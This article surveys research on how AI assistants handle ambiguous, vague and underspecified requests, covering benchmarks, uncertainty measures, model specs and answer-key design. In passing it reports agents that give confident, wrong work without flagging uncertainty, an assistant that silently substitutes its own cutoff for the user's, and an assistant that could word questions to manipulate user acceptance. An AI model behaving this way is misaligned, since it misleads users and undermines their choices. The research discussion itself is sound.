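| Qwen3.5-27B | Complete requests | Goal obscured | Most details removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
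| No special instructions | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Told to ask when needed | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| After special training | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

Two people looked at 50 requests from each of the worse sets and thought a question was necessary for at least 96% of them. The gap between that and 1.6% and 2.0% is large, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because these people also saw the complete request and knew what was missing. Most of us would guess that someone who wants five bullet points about an article wants a summary, and a wrong guess would waste only a few seconds of the user's time. But nobody could do much with "Help me work on this article". The model's guesses did make its replies worse. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a reply covered what the user wanted, the untrained model scored 0.58 on complete requests, 0.49 when the goal was obscured and 0.38 when most details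 were gone.

Telling the model to ask did not solve the problem, because it then asked about complete requests as often as incomplete ones. The training worked much better. At each point in a conversation, it compared several possible questions and favoured those that recovered more of the missing information, either immediately or later on. The skill partly carried over to AmbigQA, where the trained model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1%. However, the simulated user always cooperated, and the training reward did not depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A model trained this way may learn to notice missing information without learning when it is worth asking about.

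### Whether models ask about what matters

Tang and colleagues studied that problem with a benchmark called Ask2Decide. It contains 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or scheduling deliveries, in which the agent's records lack some facts that another party knows. A program that finds the best possible plan calculated which of these facts would change that plan. The researchers paired many of the facts that mattered with "twins", which had the same form but made no difference. In the two-vehicle example, the deadline for vehicle 1 changed the best plan, while a similar deadline for vehicle 2 did not.

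Before submitting their first plans, the agents had learned these shares of the facts:

| Model | Facts that changed the best plan | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% |

Chance might explain some of these small differences. On the 17 larger tasks where the program could prove which plan was best, the first three models learned slightly more of the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these tasks, more than on any of the smaller ones, but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

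Missing these facts made the plans much worse. Scores ranged from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans averaged 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it had all the facts from the start, so it could solve the problems but failed to find out the facts it needed. After up to two rejections and revisions, its average improved to 0.42.

The comparison with twins is a little harsh on the models. Vehicle 2's deadline of 10:40 made no difference, but the agent couldn't know the deadline without asking, and an earlier one might have ruined the plan. Even a perfect agent would ask about some twins, though it would have done better than these models on the facts that mattered, at least where it had enough questions to cover them. Each model attempted each task only once with facts missing, and Tang and colleagues describe the study as ongoing. They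 suggest that the program that scores plans could also help an agent rank its questions by showing which answers would change the plan.

### Coding agents with incomplete issues

Programmers report bugs and request new features in short reports called issues, and they often leave out things that the rest of the team already knows. *Asking What Matters* (2026) analysed 112 issues that experts had rated as badly underspecified, taken from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real issues. It found six kinds of missing information. The most common kind was missing from 65% of the issues and the rarest from 3%, and many issues lacked more than one. An agent that always asked the same question would therefore miss much of the information it needed.

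Coding agents tend to proceed without asking when they lack information they need. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when to ask for help by removing a few critical details from complex tasks. Agents solved up to 89% of the tasks with complete information and as few as 4% without those details. They made confident assumptions, reported no uncertainty, and produced plausible work that was wrong.

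Those two figures are extremes, so they don't measure a typical agent's loss. The researchers also left out details that the task required, so any agent that doesn't ask is likely to fail. An ordinary issue may leave out only details that a competent programmer could find in the code. Still, the result shows that agents that solve most of the complete tasks can fail nearly all the incomplete ones, with nothing in their output to warn the user.

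A wrong assumption probably does more damage in a new project than in a small repair. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that build software from scratch, notes that a missing requirement in such projects can affect the structure of the whole program and how other programs connect to it. An agent fixing one function can redo it in a minute, but an agent that has spent hours building a program for a single user may have to start again if it learns that fifty people will share it. A question about the number of users is therefore most useful before the work begins.

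Most tests of coding agents check only whether the final code works. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) argues that this can't show where an agent went wrong, and scores the agent's handling of unstated requirements separately from its planning and code. Developers need to know which part failed, because better programming won't help an agent that has built the wrong thing.

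### What AI companies tell their models to do

The companies that train these models do want them to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The example is mainly one of underspecification, because "clean up" can mean sorting files into folders or deleting them, and the user hasn't specified which.

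The document also sets defaults for details that instructions leave out, such as whether a user who asks for code also wants an explanation. OpenAI prefers to set these defaults in advance because a model that worked them out each time would be less predictable. Many of them are *guidelines*, the weakest kind of rule in the document, which a model can set aside if the context suggests the user wants something else.

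Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate as a guideline. That makes sense for a product that runs without anyone present to answer. In September 2025, OpenAI added stricter principles for agents. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should prefer reversible actions. OpenAI's summary of its August 18, 2026 update mentions requests that rest on false premises, but nothing new about unclear instructions.

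The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to pay attention to standards the user hasn't stated. The advice about unstated standards concerns underspecification, while the advice about literal and liberal interpretation could apply to ambiguity, vagueness or underspecification. The constitution says that stopping for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone a question while it continues with other work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

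Anthropic's advice is close to the value-of-information rule without the numbers, and OpenAI's concern with irreversible actions is consistent with that rule. These passages give a model less help with wording. The instruction to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" applies equally to "bank", "quiet" and the number of guests, so a model could follow it and still ask how many decibels the user meant by "quiet".

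## What goes wrong when one method is used for all three

An assistant can ask plenty of questions and still handle unclear requests badly, because each method relies on an assumption about the user and can make things worse when that assumption is false. An assistant that offers a choice of readings assumes that the user already meant one of them, and one that fills in a default assumes that the user won't mind which value they get.

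### Methods in the wrong place

Suppose a user whose disk is almost full writes "Move the large files to the archive", and the assistant asks "Did you mean files over 100 MB or over 1 GB?" The user had neither cutoff in mind. If they pick 1 GB because it sounds more like a large file, the assistant may move three files and leave the disk nearly full. It could have asked "The twelve biggest files take up most of the disk. Shall I move those?", which addresses the user's need for space.

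An assistant may also choose a limit itself and present it as the user's. A manager asks how many urgent complaints came in this week, the assistant answers "Four", and the manager repeats the figure to the director. But the assistant had counted a complaint as urgent only if the customer threatened to leave, so it left out someone who had waited nine weeks for a refund. If it had answered "Four customers threatened to leave, and I counted only those as urgent", the manager could have disagreed with that limit.

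An assistant can mistake a missing detail for a choice between rival readings. A user writes "Book me a flight to the Boston conference", and the assistant asks "Do you mean 3, 4 or 5 May?" when the conference is on 11 May. Listing readings works for "bank" because the word has only a few senses, but the date need not be one of the three the assistant thought of. The conference website gives the date, but an assistant that is comparing interpretations of the sentence has no reason to look there.

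Some questions are about details that don't matter. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet as a PDF, the assistant asks "Should the file name use hyphens or underscores?", and the user replies "Whatever." One such question does little harm, but if the assistant asks six of them along with "Should I include the salaries column?", the user may answer "whatever" to that too.

Methods for vague terms, such as choosing a middle value, also fail on ambiguous ones. A limit of 65 decibels is a reasonable compromise between 60 and 70, but if a user asks for a restaurant "near the bank", one halfway between the river and the bank on Mill Street may be near neither.

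Evaluations can hide these mistakes. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, uses a single grading prompt for queries that are "ambiguous, underspecified, or missing information". The prompt sorts agents' behaviour into asking, stating an assumption or showing no awareness, so the questions about 100 MB and the twelve biggest files would get the same grade. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask useful questions, reports a "vague ask rate" of 85.6%, which is how often the agent asked when an instruction lacked details. This rate doesn't show what the agent would do with a word like "large".

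### Spread among sampled answers

A common way to detect an unclear request is to give it to a model several times and measure how much the answers differ. The usual measure is entropy, used earlier for yes-or-no judgments. For any number of different answers, the formula is:

> H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of replies that give a particular answer, and Σ adds up the terms for all the answers. Entropy reaches log₂ *N* when the replies are spread evenly over *N* answers.

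The trouble is that answers can differ for several reasons, which call for different responses:

| Cause | What ten replies might contain | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings of "bank" | Five restaurants by the river and five on Mill Street | Find out which bank |
| No settled limit for "quiet" | Lists of between four and nine quiet restaurants | Choose a limit and state it |
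| Acceptable variety | Ten restaurants that would all suit the team | Pick one |
| Ignorance | Ten different closing times for one restaurant | Look it up |

Entropy can even rank requests in the wrong order. If the replies are spread evenly over eight suitable restaurants, the entropy is 3 bits, although the assistant has nothing to ask. If they are split evenly between one restaurant by the river and one on Mill Street, the entropy is 1 bit. If the assistant doesn't know how many guests are coming and every reply books a table for two, the entropy of the party size is 0, although the assistant most needs to ask about this detail.

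*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found both kinds of error. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another had several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacked something needed to answer it. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models and scored how well each picked out bad answers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the third kind of question, a good answer was a request for clarification.

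Every measure did worse on average when some or all of the questions lacked a single right answer. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before calculating their spread, scored 0.59 on single-answer questions but 0.43 on questions with several right answers, because correct replies varied and so looked like errors. It scored 0.44 on a mix of single-answer and incomplete questions, because models tended to stick to one interpretation, which made them look confident. For two of the models, though, a few measures did slightly better on questions with several right answers. The models are old, but a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 also showed a decline.

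*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate signal for ambiguity to measures of uncertainty improved predictions of when a model would be wrong, across models and datasets.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) proposes measuring the spread of readings instead of answers. Its system asks a model for possible clarifications of a question, such as whether "When did the series The Office end?" concerns the American or the British series. It then groups clarifications that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. If each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer, the spread of answers equals the spread of readings, so the answers add nothing. Otherwise the answers can mislead. A model that knows only about the American series may give its final year under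 both readings, which hides the ambiguity. A model that is sensitive to wording may give different answers to two versions of the same question.

The improvement was small. The best version of the new method scored a randomly chosen ambiguous question higher than a randomly chosen clear one 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method based on answers and 50% for guessing. But the new method generated only between a twenty-sixth and a quarter as much text.

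Counting readings also makes little sense for a vague word. If a model lists three possible limits for "quiet", the entropy can be as high as 1.6 bits, and if it lists ten, as high as 3.3 bits. The maximum rises because the model has divided the scale more finely, not because the request is less clear.

### Checking whether answers conflict

In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (August 2026), Lee, Park and colleagues look for conflict between answers instead of variety. They call a question ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under one interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct.

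Their system, ARCHIVE, first uses a small classifier to catch visibly broken questions, such as "what is the". For the rest, a language model generates up to ten different answers. Another model compares every pair and estimates whether one answer implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A final classifier uses these comparisons and the question itself to decide whether the question is ambiguous. The researchers also trained this classifier to keep the same classification when they added a false answer. A false answer typically contradicts all the others, whereas real ambiguity produces contradictions throughout the set.

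Lee and colleagues measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a method finds most questions of a given kind and rarely mislabels others as that kind. On short factual questions, with Qwen2.5-14B generating the answers, ARCHIVE scored 61 for ambiguous questions and 86 for clear ones. A method based on the entropy of the answers labelled nearly every question ambiguous, so it scored 50 for ambiguous questions and 2 for clear ones.

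Part of ARCHIVE's lead comes from training on questions that the researchers had labelled using their own definition. On a different collection it scored 79 and 69, against best competing scores of 71 and 68, so it still led, but by only one point on clear questions.

The test for conflict separates ambiguity from acceptable variety, but not from vagueness. "Is Red Deer a city?" has one meaning, yet a competent speaker might answer yes or no, and those answers conflict. The test also works less well for requests than for questions. Starting a team dinner at 7 pm conflicts with starting it at 8 pm, even though either time may be fine. Lee and colleagues excluded questions that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", so their results don't cover missing details like the number of guests.

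### Differences inside a model

A model's internal activity is another possible signal. In the September 2026 study by Regneri and colleagues, context shifted the models' activations for "structalade", an invented ambiguous word, but hardly shifted them for "papango", an invented general word meaning "mango or papaya".

The two kinds of word also affected learning differently. The researchers trained models on the two original sets of texts and on 48 altered sets, each with up to 50 invented words. When the invented words completely replaced the original words, both kinds made the texts easier to predict overall by shrinking the vocabulary. But the models did worse on passages containing ambiguous invented words than on other passages. They did better on passages containing general ones, though this difference wasn't significant when some of the original words remained.

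A detector built on the internal shift would react to "structalade" and ignore "papango". Ignoring "papango" would often be right, since a fruit salad can use either fruit, but it would be wrong for an assistant ordering the fruit, which has to choose one. The study didn't test vague words or whole instructions.

### Whether naming the problem helps

If the methods need to differ, an obvious improvement is to have the model identify the kind of problem before it replies. Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025), in *Clarifying Ambiguities*, tried this with search queries and the small model Llama 3 8B. They used three types, according to whether a query had several meanings, was too broad or was too narrow. The model wrote clarifying questions under four sets of instructions, and the researchers scored how close its best question came in meaning to one that a person had written:

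| Instructions | Qulac | ClariQ | RaoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a question | 77.9 | 79.3 | 60.0 |
| Consider these types | 77.0 | 78.8 | 59.9 |
| Explain your reasoning first | 79.2 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| Explain which types apply first | 80.6 | 82.0 | 62.4 |

Simply listing the types didn't help on any of the three datasets, but reasoning about which types applied scored 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than ordinary reasoning. When simulated users answered the questions, the search results improved too, but the advantage over ordinary reasoning was mostly small and had largely disappeared by the third question.

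Lee and colleagues compared this taxonomy and two others with their own, which has two classes of ambiguous question and two of clear ones. They kept the rest of the prompt the same. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Taxonomy in the prompt | Detecting ambiguous questions | Detecting clear questions | Quality of clarifying questions | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of ambiguity | 69.6 | 36.7 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
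| Three types from *Clarifying Ambiguities* | 65.8 | 17.1 | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| Faults in the wording | 67.9 | 28.4 | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| Lee and colleagues' four classes | 75.3 | 64.8 | 86.7 | 83.8 |

The new taxonomy made detection much better, especially for clear questions. This may be largely because the other taxonomies list only kinds of ambiguity, so the model has no label for a clear question. The clarifying questions were barely better than those from the three-type taxonomy, and slightly worse with the older LLaMA 2 7B (83.7 against 84.4). The scores measure similarity to model-written questions, so differences this small mean little.

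The experiment also had no version without a taxonomy, though a separate comparison by the same researchers came closer to including one. On short factual questions, Qwen did no better with the taxonomy and step-by-step reasoning than with a simple prompt that mentioned ambiguity. When the test included all kinds of question and supplied background documents where available, the taxonomy version scored 87 and 88, and the simple prompt scored 79 and 78. Some of that gain may have come from the reasoning.

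Models may also misidentify the problem. People often explained a question's ambiguity by pointing to missing information about its scope, but Su and Cardie found that models gave a different mix of reasons.

There is better evidence that ambiguous and missing information have different effects on agents. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints of each one either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models with four kinds of agent software, 20,160 times in all. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions. They got no replies to their questions, so the researchers estimated what replies would have been worth by replacing each run in which an agent asked with that agent's average result on the complete task:

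| What was unclear | Success if ambiguous | Success if missing | Estimated gain from asking if ambiguous | Estimated gain from asking if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.6 points | 24.1 points |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 6.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |

A developer who looked only at the average gain would miss how much more the agents' questions helped when the goal was missing. Answers about constraints could still be useful despite the small gains, because the estimate counts only questions that agents asked, and they seldom asked about constraints. An agent can't easily tell that a prohibition is missing. The zero is also harsh, since the researchers held agents to rules that nobody had told them about.

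The "ambiguous" versions were not all ambiguous in the sense used here. In one task, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary, which is closer to vagueness or delegation. So the experiment shows that removing information usually does more damage than making it less clear, but it doesn't separate the effects of ambiguity from those of vagueness.

### Context for some cases, discussion for others

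Groups of people who judge the same cases face a similar choice of remedies. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had online workers rate how similar two words were or how toxic a Wikipedia comment was by marking a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. A wide range showed that the worker was unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity, while ranges in different places showed that workers disagreed. Dong and colleagues' DELTA score, used earlier for rules, makes a similar distinction.

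The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to add context, such as an example sentence for each word or the comment to which a toxic-sounding remark had replied. A sentence about sitting on the bank of a river shows which sense of "bank" to compare with "money". The second was deliberation, in which small groups discussed cases they disagreed about and wrote guidelines for later workers, such as that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. Context mostly helps people choose a reading or fill in a missing fact, while a guideline helps them apply the same boundary.

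Each remedy worked on its own kind of problem. In the 10% of cases where workers were least sure, context reduced their uncertainty by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. In the 10% with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each task had only 50 items, so these groups were small. Extreme scores also tend to be less extreme when measured again, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway. But the other remedy produced no significant improvement in the same cases, which suggests the choice of remedy mattered.

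Applying one remedy to every item tended to reduce one problem but worsen the other. Giving workers context for every item made them surer of their own ratings but increased average disagreement by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments (neither increase was statistically significant). Giving them guidelines for every item had no significant effect on workers' certainty or disagreement. Even for the word pairs with the most disagreement, the guidelines made individual workers less sure, perhaps by giving them more to consider.

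Chen and Zhang then used the existing ratings to simulate a targeted approach, with context for the least certain items and guidelines for the most disputed ones. Average uncertainty and disagreement across all items both fell, but neither reduction was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against an overall benefit from targeting, because the simulation changed at most a fifth of the items.

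### The case for a single probability distribution

None of these experiments compared an assistant that separates ambiguity, vagueness and missing details with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. A decision theorist could argue that an assistant needn't separate them. On this view, an assistant that maximises expected value needs only one probability distribution over what the user wants and an estimate of how good each action would be in each case, whether the uncertainty comes from a word with two senses, a blurred boundary or an omission.

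This works well for many requests. Suppose the assistant is choosing between a Thai restaurant on Mill Street that reaches 66 decibels and a riverside café that reaches 58. It assigns an 80% probability to "bank" meaning the bank on Mill Street. As before, it estimates the user's noise limit at about 68 decibels with a standard deviation of 4, so the Thai restaurant has a 69% chance of being quiet enough and the café has about a 99% chance. If the two uncertainties are independent, the probability of suiting the user is 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55 for the Thai restaurant and 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.20 for the café. The assistant should choose the Thai restaurant, and it can do so without labelling "bank" as ambiguous or "quiet" as vague.

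Applying the value-of-information rule to the same distribution can show which question to ask. Learning which bank the user means would raise the chance of a suitable booking from 55% to 75%, while learning whether 66 decibels is quiet enough would raise it only to about 61%. The calculation also avoids pointless questions. Nahum and colleagues give the example "What is the tallest building in the world?", which may have the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Their method would count the question as ambiguous, but someone who wants only the building's name doesn't need a clarifying question.

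The calculation is less sound when the user hasn't formed a preference. The 69% is supposed to be the chance that the user's limit is above 66 decibels, but the user may have no limit. Their answer might then depend on how the question is worded. They might say yes to "Is 66 decibels too loud?" and also to "Is it all right if it's about as loud as last month's restaurant?", even if that restaurant reached 66.

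The single distribution can be extended to cover how the user would respond to each wording. But an assistant that scored itself by whether the user accepted its suggestion could then do well by choosing the wording most likely to make them accept whatever was easiest to book. To avoid this, it has to distinguish answers that report a preference from answers that create one. The extended model can include that distinction, but the single distribution was supposed to make much of this added structure unnecessary.

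A distribution over what each person wants also can't determine where several people should draw a shared line. Suppose 60% of users think a plan for a three-day fast is harmless and 40% think it is harmful. An assistant could predict each user's view and act on it, but then the rule against harmful advice would mean different things for different users. The developer could add consistency and fairness to the values that the assistant maximises, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give them, and more accurate data on users' opinions wouldn't settle that.

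Gur-Arieh and colleagues treat ambiguity and vagueness together for a different reason. They say the two are intertwined and most of the risks they describe apply to both. This makes sense when the concern is that a model will choose a meaning for a contested word without telling anyone, but it is less helpful to an assistant that has noticed the problem and has to decide what to say.

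## Testing how well a system interprets instructions

Most tests of AI systems have an answer key with one correct response to each item. This works for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Book a restaurant near the bank". If the key lists only riverside restaurants, an assistant that chooses one near a bank branch will lose the mark, and so might one that asks which bank the user meant. Ambiguous, vague and underspecified instructions leave different things open, so each type needs a different kind of key.

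### What a fair answer key looks like

The answer key for an ambiguous instruction is a set of readings, each with its own correct result. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) provides such keys for database questions. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a separate list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms share. The key contains a database query for each reading, and the researchers checked that the queries return different results. They measured recall (the share of valid results a system found), precision (the share of its results that were valid) and how often it found every valid result. Recall and precision are both needed, because a system could get full precision by finding one reading and stopping, and could raise its recall by listing every interpretation it could think of.

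If an answer key lists only one reading of an ambiguous sentence, a model that habitually chooses that reading can appear to understand the sentence. When Llama 3 70B, now an old model, produced a valid query for sentences with phrases like "screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts", the query applied the final phrase to both nouns about 98% of the time. The same model would have scored very poorly against a key that listed only the other reading.

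If the system can ask questions, the test also needs a user who has a particular reading in mind. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) runs each ambiguous database question twice, with a simulated user who means something different each time. A system that never asks can normally satisfy only one of the two users. With a single user, many systems could pass by luck, because models that answer without asking tend to favour the same reading. Like the test by Dutta and colleagues, this design has the drawback of treating both readings as equally common.

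For a vague instruction, the key is a range of defensible thresholds, together with the clear cases that any threshold must respect. Take the earlier range of 60 to 75 decibels for the upper limit of "quiet". Two systems sort eight rooms:

| Noise level | Key with one limit, 65 dB | Fair key | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 dB | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| 55 dB | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
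| 62 dB | Quiet | Either | Not quiet | Not quiet |
| 64 dB | Quiet | Either | Not quiet | Quiet |
| 66 dB | Not quiet | Either | Not quiet | Not quiet |
| 68 dB | Not quiet | Either | Not quiet | Not quiet |
| 78 dB | Not quiet | Not quiet | Not quiet | Not quiet |
| 90 dB | Not quiet | Not quiet | Not quiet | Not quiet |

Under the key with one limit, System P scores six out of eight and System Q scores seven. But P's answers all fit a limit of 61 decibels, which is defensible, while Q calls a room quiet at 64 decibels and not quiet at 62, which fits no limit. A fair key therefore has to score several cases together, so that P passes and Q fails.

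ABISS uses a simpler answer key for vague words. It gives a word like "recent" two exact meanings and assigns one to the simulated user. This works for users who have a date in mind, but it leaves out users who haven't decided what they mean, and it can't show whether a system applies "recent" consistently.

The answer key for an underspecified instruction gives the set of acceptable completions and marks any detail the assistant must ask about. If the assistant can't see the calendar, the key for the team dinner might accept any start time from 6 to 8 pm and any tablecloth, but require the assistant to ask how many guests there will be. An assistant that booked a table for two without asking would fail, even if it chose a good restaurant.

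VagueBench, the set of shortened requests from Zhang and colleagues, comes fairly close to this. Its answer key lists the goals and details in each complete request, about six on average. The simulated user reveals a missing item only when the model's question matches it, so the test can count how many items each question recovers. However, the key marks asking as the right first move for every shortened request, so the test doesn't separate gaps that need a question from gaps that a sensible default could fill.

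In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) defined a set of required details in theory, but found marking them for each item too expensive. Their main answer key records only whether the model should ask or answer at each point in a conversation, so a question about the tablecloth scores the same as one about the number of guests. They graded the quality of the questions separately, on a sample.

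### Steps for building a test

1. Write each instruction together with its context, such as the calendar or the database, and check that the context doesn't settle the problem.
2. Sort the items by kind, using the linguistic tests and the speaker's likely reply. Put items with more than one problem in a separate group.
3. Add a clear version of each item, because otherwise a system that always asks will get full marks.
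4. Write the key in the form that suits the item.
5. Give the item and the missing information to someone who didn't write it. If they can't reach the result in the key, repair the item or drop it.
6. Choose the measures. For ambiguous items, count the readings or users that the system serves. For vague ones, count errors on clear cases and pairs of judgments that no single threshold allows. For underspecified ones, count the required details it obtains and the needless questions it asks.
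7. Run each system without letting it ask, then with questions allowed, and then with the missing information supplied at the start.
8. Report the results for each kind separately.

Many items will fail these checks. Sullutrone and colleagues had language models write questions and then applied ten checks. Only 36% to 38% of the questions passed. One check removed ambiguous questions whose two readings gave the same result. Another required a model that hadn't written the question to reach the intended result from the hidden information. Even so, when two experts examined a sample of 130 questions, they judged only 83.1% of the database queries in the answer key correct. The researchers also found that a test built by a single model can favour that model, which is a reason to have several models or people write the items.

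Step 7 shows where a system loses points. On one of the two ABISS datasets, ten models averaged 20.3% on ambiguous questions when they couldn't ask for clarification, 64.6% when they could, and 72.4% when they knew the intended meaning from the start. In all three conditions, the researchers told the models what kind of problem each question had. After a useful reply from the simulated user, the models did almost as well as when they already knew the meaning, so most of the gap between the last two scores came from not asking. The models' ranking also changed. Qwen3.8-Flash did worse than two competitors when all of them knew the meaning, but better when they had to find it out, because it asked in 96% of conversations.

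Diagnosis is also worth scoring separately. When the models had to classify the questions themselves, they called about half of the ambiguous ones answerable. Once they recognised that a question was ambiguous or unanswerable, they usually named the right subtype. Their main difficulty was noticing that there was a problem, but a developer who saw only the final accuracy might try to teach them finer distinctions.

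### Two systems with the same total

Suppose a developer gives two assistants 30 items of each kind:

| Items handled well | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 27 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Vague | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Underspecified | 12 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Total | 60 of 90 | 60 of 90 |

System A finds out which bank the user means, then books a table for two without checking how many people are coming. It needs practice in listing what a task requires and deciding which gaps call for a question. System B asks for the number of guests but picks a bank without mentioning the other one, so it needs practice in listing the possible readings of an instruction. Practice in listing readings could help System B get up to 18 more items right, and System A at most three.

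The equal scores on vague items may also come from different faults. One system might call a nightclub quiet, while the other gets every clear case right but changes its limit from room to room. With only 30 items, two systems that would each handle 70% of such items in the long run could easily differ by three or four through luck, although luck is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 15.

Which system is better depends on what users send. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five benchmarks. It labelled 18.3% of them incomplete, 1.9% ambiguous and 18.7% subjective, such as a question about the greatest philosopher of the twentieth century. If we treat "subjective" as a rough stand-in for "vague" and weight the three scores by these shares, System A gets 57% and System B gets 78%. The weights are crude, since one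 query could have several labels. But they show why a test with equal numbers of items of each type is a poor predictor of how often users will be satisfied, even though it is good for finding faults.

ClarifyMT-Bench reports a similar result with real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, both now old, averaged 74.8% and 74.7% at deciding whether to ask or answer. When the simulated user had just given a precise reply, the models should have answered, which Claude did 36.8% of the time and Qwen 93.8%. When the reply was vague or partial, they should have asked again, which Claude did 94.8% of the time and Qwen 67.7%. Claude's developer would therefore want it to ask fewer questions, while Qwen's would want it to ask more.

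The same benchmark shows how an average score can make a simple policy look better than it is. The simulated users reply in six ways, four of which generally call for another question. If this were always true, a model that asked a question every time would average 67%, slightly more than the 64.2% that OpenAI's o3 achieved.

### One label for different problems

A developer who looks for a ready-made test of vagueness will find several that test something else:

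| Benchmark | Its label | Example | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA | Vagueness | "Who issued CD Special?" (a bank, a branch or both) | Several readings, or a general term |
| VagueBench | Vague | "Help me work on this article" | Underspecification |
| ABISS | Lexical vagueness | "List recent courses" | Vagueness |
| ABISS | Missing user knowledge | "What are my courses?" | Underspecification |
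| ClarifyMT-Bench | Ambiguity | "Please tell me about the seal" | Ambiguity |
| ClarifyMT-Bench | Ambiguity | "Recommend a good movie" | Mainly vagueness |
| ClarifyMT-Bench | Ambiguity | "I need the weather forecast for New York" | Underspecification |

Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that many people distinguish vagueness from ambiguity, but they treat vagueness as a type of ambiguity for simplicity. Their answer key of two or three queries suits their examples well, and only the label is misleading.

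Because of these differences, some scores with the same label can't be compared. If a model finds 80% of the valid results for AMBROSIA's "vague" questions but asks about only 10% of VagueBench's "vague" requests, that doesn't show that it handles vagueness inconsistently, because neither figure measures where it draws the line for a word like "recent". For the same reason, comparing a 2024 AMBROSIA score with a 2026 VagueBench score doesn't measure progress on vagueness, and averaging the two doesn't give a vagueness score. An "ambiguity" score from ClarifyMT-Bench also isn't comparable with one for AMBROSIA's structurally ambiguous questions, because the ClarifyMT-Bench score covers films and weather forecasts.

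Comparing two systems on the same benchmark is still fair. A developer can also regroup the results if the benchmark reports them by subtype, as ClarifyMT-Bench does. On the first message of a conversation, o3 asked about 90.6% of the words with two meanings, 77.6% of the missing times and 67.1% of terms like "good". These figures show its strengths better than its average of 71.8% does, although each subtype has only 85 items.

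### When the question is at fault

A system can also get a low score because the test is unclear. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, looked for underspecified questions in four widely used question-answering benchmarks. They use "underspecified" broadly, to include ambiguous and vague questions. The question in their title doesn't specify the championship, the date or what counts as richest. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, but the answer key has Manchester City.

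A small language model, Qwen3-4B, classified 3,824 questions. It called 15.9% of those from TriviaQA underspecified and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, with the other two benchmarks in between. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote these questions to make them clear, and each answered the other's rewrites. Scores show how closely the words of the answers matched the key, out of 100:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
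|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

Seven of the eight scores rose. On a second measure, for which a language model judged the answers, all eight did.

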